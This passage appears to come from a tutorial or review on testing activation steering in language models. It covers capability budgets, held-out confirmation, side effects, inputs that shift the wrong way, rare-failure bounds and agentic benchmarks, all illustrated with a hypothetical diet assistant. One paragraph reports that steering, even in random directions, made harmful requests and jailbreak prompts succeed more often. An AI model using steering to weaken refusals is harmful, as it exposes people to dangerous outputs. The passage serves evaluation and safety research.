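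A harmless vector can still fail this test. If steering changes 8 per cent of answers, as it does here, but does no damage on average, the company needs about 6,300 questions for a four-in-five chance of passing with a 1-point limit. With a 3-point limit, it needs about 700.

### Selecting a strength, freezing it and confirming it

Raj built a full procedure around such budgets and tried it on Contrastive Activation Addition. He steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, which makes 56 cases. The protected abilities were academic knowledge (the MMLU benchmark), school science (ARC-Challenge) and choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage (HellaSwag). For each case, the procedure has five steps:

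1. Build the vector from one part of the behaviour data.
2. Choose the layer on a second part, by how far steering moves the behaviour in both directions. Capability scores play no role yet.
3. At that layer, run the three benchmarks at each strength and discard every strength that breaks the budget.
4. From the remaining strengths, take the one with the largest effect on the behaviour. Zero always remains, so the procedure can end by choosing no steering.
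5. Freeze that setting and test it on behaviour and benchmark questions that no earlier step has used. A setting that fails doesn't get a second try.

A strength α is feasible in step 3 if

$$\min_k\ \mathrm{LCB}_{95}\big[\Delta A_k(\alpha)\big]\ \ge\ -\varepsilon$$

where ΔA_k is the change in accuracy on benchmark k, LCB₉₅ is its lower 95 per cent confidence bound and ε is the budget. Taking the minimum means that a gain in science can't pay for a loss in general knowledge. In these invented results, all in percentage points, the last three columns are lower bounds:

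| Strength | Gain in behaviour | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| 1.0 | 11 | −1.2 | −1.9 | −2.4 |
| 1.5 | 14 | −2.0 | −3.1 | −4.4 |
| 2.0 | 12 | −4.0 | −6.2 | −9.0 |

A budget of 1 point allows only strength 0.5, a budget of 3 allows 1.0, and a budget of 5 allows 1.5. Raj calls the largest gain available at each budget the behaviour–capability frontier.

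The gains in behaviour carried over to new questions almost unchanged. Across the 109 different settings that the procedure chose, the average gain was 0.125 on the selection data and 0.124 on the held-out data, measured as a shift in the probability of the intended answer out of two. The rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945. Staying within the budget on new questions was harder:

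| Budget | Cases with steering chosen | Gain and budget both confirmed | Share of steered cases | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Raj reports results as shares of the steered cases only, which leaves out the 32 of 56 cases where a 1-point budget led to no steering. As a share of all 56 cases, the 1-point budget's result looks much worse. Relaxing the budget from 3 points to 5 adds only three confirmed cases.

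With a 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect on behaviour, so nearly all the failures came from the benchmarks. Raj warns that some of these failures may be due to wide confidence intervals rather than real damage, which fits the arithmetic above, since his benchmark sets had between 1,172 and 1,500 questions. Selection probably adds to the problem, because a procedure that picks the most effective strength within the budget will sometimes pick one that passed by luck and may fail on new questions. The confirmation therefore has to use separate data.

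The results also differed by model. With a 1-point limit, Mistral had four confirmed settings out of five, while Llama 2 had none out of three. With a 3-point limit, Mistral had the fewest confirmed settings, 8 of 14, and Qwen2.5 had 12.

Raj's vectors beat his matched controls on average, but not at every setting. Across all models, 72.5 per cent of the vectors beat the 97.5th percentile of their shuffled controls, but for Llama 3.1 only 53.1 per cent did. He drew only 20 directions of each kind per setting, so the percentile is a rough estimate, and he treats the comparison as descriptive.

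### Losses outside the budget

Raj took the settings chosen under the 3-point budget and tested two abilities that the budget didn't cover. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10.24 points on average, more than three times the drop allowed on the benchmarks the budget covered. Perplexity on WikiText-2, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63 per cent, with larger increases where steering was stronger. Each maths result rests on only 64 problems, and the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 conditions when each was considered separately.

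Free-form answers were a different kind of gap, because Raj had chosen every setting on two-option questions. A judge model scored replies from 0 to 4 without knowing which had been steered:

| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy in the intended direction. Steering towards refusal slightly reduced it, and steering away from hallucination increased it. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human readers' judgments, and there were only 24 prompts per behaviour. When Raj steered Llama 3.1 away from refusal, 7 of the 24 prompts produced replies that were still running after 4,096 tokens. He reports this count but removed those prompts before judging, so the scores don't reflect them.

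A steering vector can also shift behaviours other than its target. Raj steered each of seven behaviours and measured the other six, to see whether the angle between two vectors predicts how much one affects the other's behaviour. The angle weakly predicted the direction of the effect (a correlation of 0.29) and barely predicted its size (0.04). These side effects were largest about two-fifths of the way through the layers, which is also where the procedure had placed most of its vectors in three of the four models. So the best layer for steering a behaviour may also be one where steering disturbs other behaviours more.

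*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful starting list of further abilities to protect, with tests of fluency, language understanding, knowledge, maths, instruction-following, social bias, truthfulness and the handling of harmful requests. But every extra limit gives a harmless vector another chance to fail. If it passes each test 95 per cent of the time, independently, it passes three together 86 per cent of the time and ten together only 60 per cent. The diet company would do better to protect the abilities its users rely on, such as calorie arithmetic and reading food labels, with enough questions for each. It can then claim that those abilities stayed within their limits on questions like the ones it used, but it can't extend that claim to untested abilities such as translating a recipe.

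### Related behaviour and harder versions of it

General benchmarks measure little that is closely related to most steering targets. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, argue that testers should separately check general abilities, behaviour closely related to the target, and whether that related behaviour holds up on harder inputs. They tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters.

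In one of their two cases, the aim was to make a model follow a passage supplied with a question, even when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. The related behaviour is answering from memory when there is no passage. The harder version adds a passage on the same topic that doesn't answer the question. Someone might ask who won the college basketball championship in 1994, for example, and supply a passage about the winner in 1996. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

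| Test | Accuracy without steering | Change across the five methods, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Passage contradicts memory | 35% | +17 to +22 |
| No passage | 49% | −6 to +3 |
| Irrelevant passage | 46% | −21 to −25 |

Four of the five methods also left general knowledge and maths nearly intact on this model, but all five cut its accuracy by about half when the passage was irrelevant. A tester who checked only general knowledge and maths would have approved those four. On Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy with an irrelevant passage fell from 25 per cent to between 1 and 8 per cent. This makes sense, since a model pushed to rely on whatever passage it receives will rely on useless ones too.

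The result on related behaviour was good partly because of how Goyal and Daumé set the strength. They chose it to balance the target against that same behaviour, which in effect protected it, as Raj protected his three benchmarks. This choice didn't protect accuracy with irrelevant passages, and adding examples of the related behaviour to the data used to build the vectors didn't prevent its loss.

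Their other case was steering that makes models less likely to refuse harmless requests. The steered models still refused most openly harmful requests, but prompts designed to defeat their safeguards worked more often. *The Rogue Scalpel*, in its ICLR 2026 version, reports that even steering in a random direction could raise compliance with harmful requests from 0 to between 1 and 13 per cent. Refusal of harmful requests should therefore be a protected behaviour for any vector, including one whose target is unrelated to safety.

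The diet company already limits how often its assistant disputes true statements. It should apply the same limit separately to true statements that sound like myths, such as "frozen vegetables can be as nutritious as fresh ones". An assistant that has only become more suspicious would dispute these while still accepting "spinach contains iron".

### Earlier studies without a fixed budget

Researchers were measuring side effects before they started setting limits on them. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU stayed roughly intact between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that range. The researchers found this range, which they called a "sweet spot", by looking at the results. Those results were noisy because they estimated accuracy from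 ten sampled answers per question.

Steering within this range preserved the model's general knowledge but still changed attitudes other than the one targeted. When a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias was turned up from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score rose by 10 per cent and its age bias score by 13 per cent. A feature for anti-abortion views changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while the feature for immigration changed it by 3.9 per cent. A feature's label is therefore a poor guide to which side effects need limits. However, two features for neutrality and multiple perspectives tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories tested, and one of them did so without reducing accuracy on the bias questions.

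Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, came closer to setting a limit on side effects. They steered four models towards simple topics such as coffee, chess and yoga, and plotted how often the topic appeared against the coherence of the text. Of the methods they ran on several models, the logit lens and the tuned lens worked best. Both translate activations into scores for words. The researchers raised the relevant scores and translated them back into activations. The logit lens got the topic into the text about 50 per cent of the time, and the tuned lens about 60 per cent, while average coherence stayed within one point of normal. This limits the loss of coherence, but coherent text can still be wrong, and they didn't test knowledge or reasoning.

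Damage to a model's knowledge can be mistaken for refusal. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) steered Phi-3 Mini with a refusal feature, and the model refused more safe requests and scored lower on tests of factual recall and reasoning. It never refused a test question, so refusals can't account for the lower scores.

### Compared with what?

In one recent evaluation, the damage was large enough to question whether the tool was usable. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a product from the company Goodfire that takes a description such as "be funny" and finds sparse-autoencoder features to produce it. They applied 14 such descriptions to two Llama models answering 171 MMLU questions, and a judge model scored how well each reply fitted the description:

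| Method | 8B: behaviour | 8B: accuracy | 70B: behaviour | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.78 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 85.5% |
| Request in the prompt | 2.98 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 79.0% |

Steering the smaller model to be educational and accessible gave the worst result, cutting its accuracy to 24.7 per cent, about what guessing among four options would give.

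The abstract reports a fall from 66 to 46 per cent for the smaller model, which compares Auto Steer with prompting. Compared with the unsteered models, the loss is 17.8 points for the smaller model and 12.1 for the larger. The study used only the vendor's default steering strength, and a lower one might have done less harm.

People who favour steering can argue that it should be compared with prompting and fine-tuning, which also have side effects, rather than with an untouched model. Some evidence supports them. In limited experiments on political topics, Anthropic found that prompts had off-target effects comparable to those of features. In the Auto Steer table, prompting seems to do almost no damage to accuracy, partly because it changed behaviour so little. On the larger model, it moved the behaviour score by only 0.02, so the undamaged accuracy shows very little about how much accuracy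 would fall if prompting had a strong effect.

A fair comparison therefore needs methods at the same level of effect, which requires each method's full curve of side effects against effect. Yang and colleagues plotted these curves for 23 methods on two Gemma models, scoring prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning for side effects in the same way as steering. No activation-steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than the best kind of prompt they tested without causing more side effects overall. That supports prompting as the default, though the two models are small and the overall score depends on how the tests were combined. Steering could still produce strong effects, because its strength can be adjusted. Its side effects also tended to grow with prompts in languages other than English, so a side-effect budget confirmed in English may not hold in Korean.

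The diet company can make the same comparison with an instruction to correct any false statement before answering. Suppose the instruction brings endorsement down to 9 per cent and raises the rate at which the assistant disputes true statements by 0.5 points. Based on the company's sweep, the vector should reach 9 per cent at a strength of about 0.14. If the vector raises disputes of true statements by 1.5 points at that strength, the instruction is better for that target. If the vector can bring endorsement down to 5 per cent and no wording of the instruction can, the company has a reason to use the vector, provided that disputes still rise by no more than the 2 points in its claim. That limit applies even if a prompt would cause more disputes, because the users who are wrongly contradicted are no better off for it.

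## Testing whether the effect holds across inputs

The diet company's endorsement rates are averages, but each user sees only the reply to their own message. A vector that works on average can still make the assistant more likely to agree with a particular false statement.

### What an average shift leaves out

Suppose the company measures, for each message, how much steering raises the probability that the assistant corrects the error. The probability rises by 0.35 on two thirds of the messages and falls by 0.10 on the other third:

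$$\tfrac{2}{3}(0.35)+\tfrac{1}{3}(-0.10)=0.20$$

The average shift is +0.20, but no message shifts by that amount. The average would be the same if every message shifted by 0.20, or if a fifth of them went from certain agreement to certain correction and the rest didn't move. Testing more messages doesn't distinguish these cases. With 300 messages, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends only about 0.024 on either side of the average, but a third of the messages still shift in the wrong direction.

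The average also depends on the mix of messages. Suppose the vector shifts the output in the wrong direction only when the user cites a doctor or a trainer. If those messages grow from a third of the traffic to four fifths, the average shift drops from +0.20 to −0.01, even though the vector's effect on each kind of message hasn't changed.

The company should therefore publish the whole distribution of shifts, the share of messages that move the wrong way, and separate results for each topic and wording. To test wording, it can present the same false statement as a flat claim, as a question, and as something a doctor said. It can also repeat the test under any system prompt it plans to use. It should choose these subgroups before seeing the results, because if it checks enough of them, some will look bad by chance.

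The effect of steering on a single message is hard to measure from sampled replies. If the assistant corrects an error 60 per cent of the time and steering does nothing, comparing ten steered replies with ten unsteered ones will still show fewer corrections with steering for about 40 per cent of messages. The company needs many replies per message or a measure without sampling noise. Two-option questions avoid this noise because the tester can read the probability of each answer directly from the model, but they are very different from free conversation.

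### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues identified this problem in 2024 in two models that are now old, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They used 40 datasets of two-option questions and fitted a separate slope of preference against steering strength for each question. Every behaviour had some negative slopes, where steering backfired, and in several datasets almost half the slopes were negative. In some of the datasets where steering worked poorly, the slopes formed two clusters, one of them occasionally below zero, so the average described neither cluster.

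Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some datasets steered more easily when "A" was the intended answer and others when "B" was, and many steered more easily towards "Yes" than "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and words in the training data, so balancing doesn't remove this bias. The bias accounted for much of the variation between questions on some datasets, but on others most of the variation remained unexplained. The diet assistant doesn't answer with letters, but the company could check whether steering works equally well when the right reply starts with "yes" and when it starts with "no".

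Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and reused vectors they had built without those instructions. Steering mostly still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well under the original prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though the effect was smaller on average. Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem in practice because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't already show. The correlations compare whole datasets, so they don't measure whether steering keeps working on the same questions after the prompt changes.

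Braun and colleagues' figure of one third is an average over 36 datasets, and the share of questions that moved the wrong way ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across them. A move the wrong way can be too small to change the model's answer. For example, if the log-odds of the intended answer drop from 4.0 to 3.8, its probability only falls from 98.2 to 97.8 per cent. It is therefore best to read the share of wrong-way moves alongside their size and the number of answers that change.

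Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extends the same experiments and compares seven types of training prompt. The types used different combinations of an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. No type was clearly best, and none fixed the problem. Depending on the type, steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on between 29 and 43 per cent of questions.

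Mostly the same datasets were easy to steer with all seven types, and correlations between types were often above 0.8. The correlations were much weaker for individual questions, and one type's results were negatively correlated with those of many others. Two vectors can therefore have similar averages but fail on different inputs, so if the diet company rebuilds its vector, the old list of problem messages may no longer apply.

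### Agreement and separation in the training data

Braun and colleagues explain the differences between datasets by two properties of the activations used to build the vector. The first is how closely the difference for each training pair, d_i, lines up with the steering vector v:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i\cdot v}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The pair differences from the earlier example, (2, 1) and (2, −1), have an agreement of 0.89. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) are just as long, but most of their length cancels out when they are averaged to (1, 0), so their agreement is 0.45. In the thesis, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector on the datasets where steering worked best, and more than four times as long where it worked worst. The lengths of the differences varied about as much on the good datasets as on the bad ones,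 so inconsistent direction is a more likely cause of poor steering than inconsistent length.

The second property is how well the steering direction separates the two classes of activations, those with the behaviour and those without it. Braun projects all of them onto the line through the two class averages and computes

$$d'=\frac{|m_+-m_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2+s_-^2)/2}}$$

where m₊ and m₋ are the averages along that line and s₊ and s₋ the standard deviations. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4, and for bell-shaped distributions about 2 per cent of activations fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. With standard deviations of 2, d′ is 1 and about 31 per cent do. Datasets with higher agreement and higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

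Braun concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple a method for some behaviours. A result in the thesis gives this some support. Even on a dataset where steering worked badly, a trained classifier found a direction that separated the two classes with little overlap. The model evidently represented the two answers differently, but the steering vector's direction did not separate them cleanly.

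Agreement between pairs may accompany steerability without causing it. Putting instructions in the training prompts raised agreement so much that, with no answer filled in, ten pairs were enough to give nearly the final vector on most datasets. Yet these vectors steered no more reliably. The instruction probably adds the same difference to every pair, so the pairs agree whether or not that difference has much to do with the behaviour. Agreement is therefore a safer measure for comparing datasets built the same way than for choosing between ways of building a vector.

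### Two studies that seem to disagree

Properties like these would be most useful if they could predict which vectors will fail before anyone runs a full test, but the published results on this appear to conflict. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) found that separation predicts success well, while Bas and Novak's study of 50 behaviours found that it doesn't.

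| | Bhattarai and Alhanai | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Distance between the class averages, relative to the spread within each class | Distance between positive and negative examples, with no adjustment for spread |
| Measure of success | Slope of the model's preference on two-option questions | A judge's score for the trait in free text |
| Tests | 38 datasets, six models, many layers | 50 behaviours, one model, one layer |
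| Correlation | 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model | −0.045 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai's predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_+)+\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_-)}$$

The denominator is the total variance within the two classes. Take two behaviours whose class averages are both 2 apart, one with a total variance of 2 and the other with 16. Their ratios are 2 and 0.25, but Bas and Novak's predictor would treat them as equal. (Their paper describes the predictor inconsistently, once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores.)

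The measures of success differ even more. A slope measures change, whereas Bas and Novak's score measures how strongly the steered output shows a trait, so a trait the model already shows strongly can score well even if steering adds nothing. A longer vector also steers more strongly at any given coefficient, which can lower the score in free text, where their trait scores rose and then fell as steering got stronger.

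Vector length, however, may inflate the positive result. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not scale their vectors to a common length, so a vector twice as long changes the activations twice as much and, while the response stays linear, doubles the slope. The length is also in the numerator of their ratio, so some of the correlation between the ratio and the slope is built in. But they report that the full ratio predicted better than either of its parts alone in five of the six models on their persona datasets. The ratio also tracked more than length in artificial data with a known true direction, where its correlation with how closely the vector matched that direction was 0.91.

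The two studies are therefore compatible. Separation relative to spread helps predict which datasets will steer well on two-option questions, but raw distance is almost no help in predicting how a steered model will score in free text. A direct test would compute the ratio of separation to spread for the 50 behaviours and compare it with the change in free-text scores at a strength below overdrive. Even a correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variation between datasets unexplained, and it can't be used to identify which messages will fail.

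*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested another predictor of steering success: how often the top-scoring word at a layer, read off with the logit lens, was the right answer. Across 24 families of concepts with matched formats and two possible answers, the highest rate at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Across families with mixed formats, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. The company would have to check any predictor on tasks like its own before relying on it.

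A statistically significant correlation can also be too weak to use. Khan and colleagues tried to predict how easily sparse-autoencoder features steer from how strongly their activity rises and falls together. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they found a correlation of −0.134 (p = 0.02), which they did not treat as a reliable predictor.

### Predicting the outcome from the first tokens

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* predicts the result of steering for each reply instead of each dataset. The researchers generated 1.4 million steered replies covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts, and a judge model classified each reply as lacking the concept, showing it in a coherent answer, or broken down from too much steering. They steered the model for its first few tokens, ran the same tokens through it again without steering, and compared the activations at several layers. A classifier built from decision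 trees used this comparison to predict the reply's class, relying mostly on the first two tokens.

The study scores the predictions with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, where 1 is perfect. A class's F1 combines the share of predictions of that class that were right with the share of its actual cases that the classifier found. For mean-difference vectors, the classifier scored about 0.8 on new combinations of prompts and concepts it had seen in training, and about 0.7 on unseen concepts. It correctly identified 87 to 93 per cent of the replies that had broken down, but did worse on successful replies, labelling 20 to 37 per cent of them as having too little steering.

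The classifier is good at shortening the search for a working strength. Trying up to 20 strengths for each prompt, in the order the classifier recommended, found one that worked almost as often as trying them all, and used about 11 per cent as many generated tokens. But a judge still had to check full replies until one succeeded, so the result shows how often steering can work when each message gets its own strength. The diet company claims that one fixed strength will work for all messages, which is harder to achieve.

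The company could use such a classifier to turn steering off when it predicts a breakdown. At the published rates, it would miss between 7 and 13 of every 100 breakdowns. It would also miss a fluent reply that wrongly contradicts the user, since the study counts a coherent answer containing the concept as a success. The three models had between 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, so the company would need to retrain and retest the classifier on its own model.

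### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Some replies would be unacceptable even at a rate far below the company's 5 per cent, such as agreeing with a user that a little peanut is safe for someone with a severe allergy. Suppose the company draws 300 such messages at random, steers the assistant at strength 0.2, and finds no reply that endorses the error. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^300. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

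$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

The bound is about 1 per cent, so the test result is compatible with up to 10,000 dangerous replies in a million messages of this kind. The true rate could be zero, but if it were half a per cent, a test of this size would still produce no dangerous replies about 22 per cent of the time.

For other test sizes, if no failures occur, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. With no failures in the 200 pregnancy messages in the company's main test, the bound for that topic would be about 1.5 per cent. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 messages without a failure. One failure in 300 messages would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

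The bound holds only if the trials are independent, and they often aren't. If the 300 messages are ten rewordings of each of 30 false statements, and the rewordings tend to fail together, the test may provide little more information than 30 independent trials, which would put the bound at nearly 10 per cent. The bound for 300 independent messages also rises, from 1 to about 1.25 per cent, if the judge misses one dangerous endorsement in five.

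The calculation doesn't apply to deliberately chosen inputs, because it assumes that future messages come from the same source as the test messages. Suppose one allergy message in 100,000 has a wording that makes the steered assistant endorse the error. A random test of 300 messages has a 0.3 per cent chance of including one. But someone who looks for that wording can find it, send it a thousand times and post it online, and the failure rate then depends on how many people copy it.

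If a model gives dangerous replies to 10 per cent of the hard messages written by the company's own testers, each failure proves that a dangerous reply is possible, but the 10 per cent is neither the failure rate in ordinary use nor an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. Finding no failures in 300 such attempts doesn't put a 1 per cent upper limit on the failure rate either, because a more skilled tester might have succeeded on the first try. The company should report the random test and the deliberate search separately, and say who did the search, for how long and with what access to the model.

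## Testing in realistic tasks and longer interactions

The diet company's claim covers only first messages, and its test scores one reply to each. Suppose the assistant also keeps a food diary, and a user writes "log my orange juice as zero sugar, since sugar from fruit doesn't count". The steered assistant might explain that the sugar does count and then log zero anyway. A judge who reads only the reply would label the reply a correction, but the diary would be wrong, and so would any later answer that relies on the diary.

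### From one answer to a long task

On a two-option question, steering only has to change one token, "A" or "B". *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that in free writing, the effect must hold across a whole response and no single token represents the behaviour. A researcher could build the steering vector from the activations just before the reply begins, at its last token, or averaged over all its tokens. Each choice captures something different; the activations before the reply, for example, can reflect only what the model is about to do. Success on two-option questions may not carry over to free writing. In Raj's free-form test, steering towards refusal slightly reduced refusal.

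Early changes also affect later text. The model continues from its own words, so a different opening sentence can lead to a different answer. The steered activations stay in the attention cache (the stored results that later tokens draw on), and edits made throughout a long answer could add up until the text breaks down. *VERS* (2026) tested this by adding a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer to reduce expressions of doubt. The vector removed 99 to 100 per cent of detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph, so its effect did not fade. However, the detector relied on English marker words and could have missed doubt expressed in other words.

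Small error rates also add up over a conversation. Suppose the assistant endorses 5 per cent of false statements, and a user makes ten of them, one per message. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one endorsement is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. If they aren't, the chance could be anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent. Pinto's comparison with chat showed that the company may also need a different strength to get the same effect in an agent.

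### Scoring the decision and the finished task

RealControlBench tests whether steering is still useful when the model has a task to finish. Cai and colleagues compared it with prompting on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B in five areas:

| Area | Target | What they check alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | A format rule, such as using no commas | The reply is coherent and answers the question |
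| Tool use | Calling a tool, asking for missing information, or declining | The model makes the right call once it has what it needs |
| Reasoning accuracy | More correct answers in maths | The gain carries over to other maths competitions |
| Reasoning length | Shorter working | The answers are still correct |
| Safety awareness | Labelling an agent's next command safe or unsafe | The F1 score for unsafe commands |

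In one tool-use example, a user asks the model to adjust the sound level without naming a level. The model should ask for one, and when the user says 70, it should call the volume tool with that value. The follow-up counts as a success only if both steps are right. In a separate set of longer conversations, the model works with tools that actually run, and the score depends on the results as well as on asking or declining at the right point. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B:

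| Method | First decision | Follow-up | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 32.00% | 13.00% | 8.33% |
| Prompt | 40.50% | 24.50% | 9.50% |
| PCA | 42.00% | 16.25% | 9.50% |
| LAT | 40.33% | 18.00% | 10.50% |

PCA steers along the direction in which the example activations vary most, and LAT does the same for the differences between paired examples. PCA ranks above prompting on first decisions, but only by nine out of 600, which could easily be chance. On follow-ups, it trails prompting by 33 out of 400.

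The two columns also cover different examples. A request that the model can carry out immediately has no follow-up, so PCA's lead may come from those requests. Another possible cause is that the same vector stays on for the second turn. A vector that makes the model ask questions could interfere after the user has answered. Unlike an instruction, a fixed vector can't include the condition "if information is missing".

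In the longer conversations, the best steering method beat prompting on all three models, but hardly any conversations succeeded. On Gemma, the success rate was 1.17 per cent with steering and 1.00 per cent with prompting, a difference of one conversation in 600.

Prompting's lead over steering was by far the largest on format rules, where its average success was between 89.9 and 95.6 per cent, compared with 28.0 to 39.3 per cent for the best steering method on each model. No steering method got a model to end its reply with "Hope this helps!" Cai and colleagues chose the steering settings on the same questions they used for the final score, which should have favoured steering.

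One steering method also failed when scored on both length and accuracy. It shortened Llama's working by 22.8 per cent, but accuracy fell from 50.6 to 33.8 per cent. Asking for brevity in the prompt shortened the working by 29.6 per cent and left accuracy at 47.2 per cent.

Steering did better on maths accuracy. Qwen solved 8 more of 280 problems when steered with a direction from a trained classifier than when unsteered, and 6 fewer when prompted. Such gains didn't transfer reliably. LAT raised Llama's score from 10 to 14 out of 40 on one competition but lowered it from 2 to 1 out of 30 on another, and these test sets are too small to be conclusive.

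LAT also beat prompting at labelling commands on two of the three models. On Qwen it reached 48.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 46.9 for prompting and 37.2 without steering. But 187 of the 288 commands were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have scored 65 per cent. LAT improved accuracy on this measure, but the result is too weak to rely on for screening commands.

### Exact targets

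The failure with "Hope this helps!" fits the earlier result for the word "hooray", which comes from SteerEval, an ACL 2026 benchmark by Xu and colleagues. One set of its personality targets runs from expressing autonomy, to expressing it through self-directed choice, to using the word "self-authored". On Qwen-2.5-7B, the personality targets had these average scores, again on the combined scale from 0 to 4:

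| Method | General aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.76 | 2.70 | 3.30 |
| Mean-difference vector | 2.78 | 3.07 | 0.07 |
| Trained vector | 2.70 | 3.16 | 0.71 |

Steering matched prompting on general aims and beat it on manner of expression. It fell behind almost entirely at the last level, exact wording, where the mean-difference vector scored no better than the unsteered model. Stronger steering often didn't improve exact wording, even when it damaged the rest of the reply.

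Steering language features and sentiment was already less reliable at the middle level, so how specific a target can be depends on its type. If the diet company wants every answer about pregnancy to end with a fixed warning, it should put the warning in the prompt or add it with ordinary software.

### One setting under changed prompts

A company usually sets a steering strength once and leaves it, while its users change the wording, role and language of their requests. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, recreated this by choosing one strength for each method on calibration data and keeping it for every later test. A method has to pass three gates:

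- *Controllability*: it moves the target behaviour far enough, and consistently enough, on ordinary inputs.
- *Utility*: it preserves scores on general benchmarks.
- *Robustness*: it keeps its results when the testers add a role, change the template, switch language, give fewer examples, or encode the text in Base64 (which turns it into a string of letters, digits and symbols).

On the refusal task, Ding and colleagues report results for two methods on four models, and all eight combinations failed the first gate. Contrastive Activation Addition still had an effect on every model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, it raised the average probability of the intended answer from 0.65 to 0.77. It failed because the gate requires all three of a high enough score, a large enough improvement and low variation. A company with less demanding thresholds could therefore accept the same result. Contrastive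 Activation Addition passed the utility gate on all four models, but ITI, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens), failed it on all four.

Encoding the text in Base64 lowered scores most consistently. On the hallucination questions, the steered Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 0.78 to 0.49. This drop may not mean that steering failed, because a small model may be unable to read Base64, and guessing between two answers gives 0.5. The robustness score divides the steered result under stress by the steered result on ordinary inputs, so it falls whether the vector stops working or the model stops understanding the question. Dividing the steered model's *gain* over an unsteered model under stress by its gain on ordinary inputs would separate the two causes.

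Changing the role is a fairer test. With Contrastive Activation Addition, an added role lowered the hallucination score on the same model from 0.78 to 0.67, but raised the refusal score on Llama-2-13B-Chat from 0.75 to 0.86. A company therefore can't assume that a new system prompt will only weaken its steering vector's effect. But the benchmark uses only multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't test long replies.

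### Steering towards correct reasoning

If a model's activations reveal whether its reasoning is on track, pushing them towards "on track" might help. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested this on a number puzzle in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. The model gets six numbers and must combine some of them to reach a target. For example, given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, it can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. Starting with 6 × 75 = 450 is also legal, but it leads to a dead end and the model has to go back. The puzzle lets the researchers check after each step whether the target is still reachable.

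They trained a small model on the puzzle, and it solved 71 per cent of test problems. Simple classifiers could predict from its activations whether its final answer would be right. By the end of the model's working, the classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.94, meaning they ranked a random correct attempt above a random incorrect one about 94 per cent of the time.

Steering along such directions didn't make the model better. In one test on 256 problems, a mean-difference direction turned 5 wrong answers right and 4 right answers wrong. A classifier's direction, applied to all 22 available attention heads, corrected 3 wrong answers but made 7 right ones wrong. The researchers also trained a vector directly to make correct final answers more likely, but it didn't consistently help either when the model wrote new solutions.

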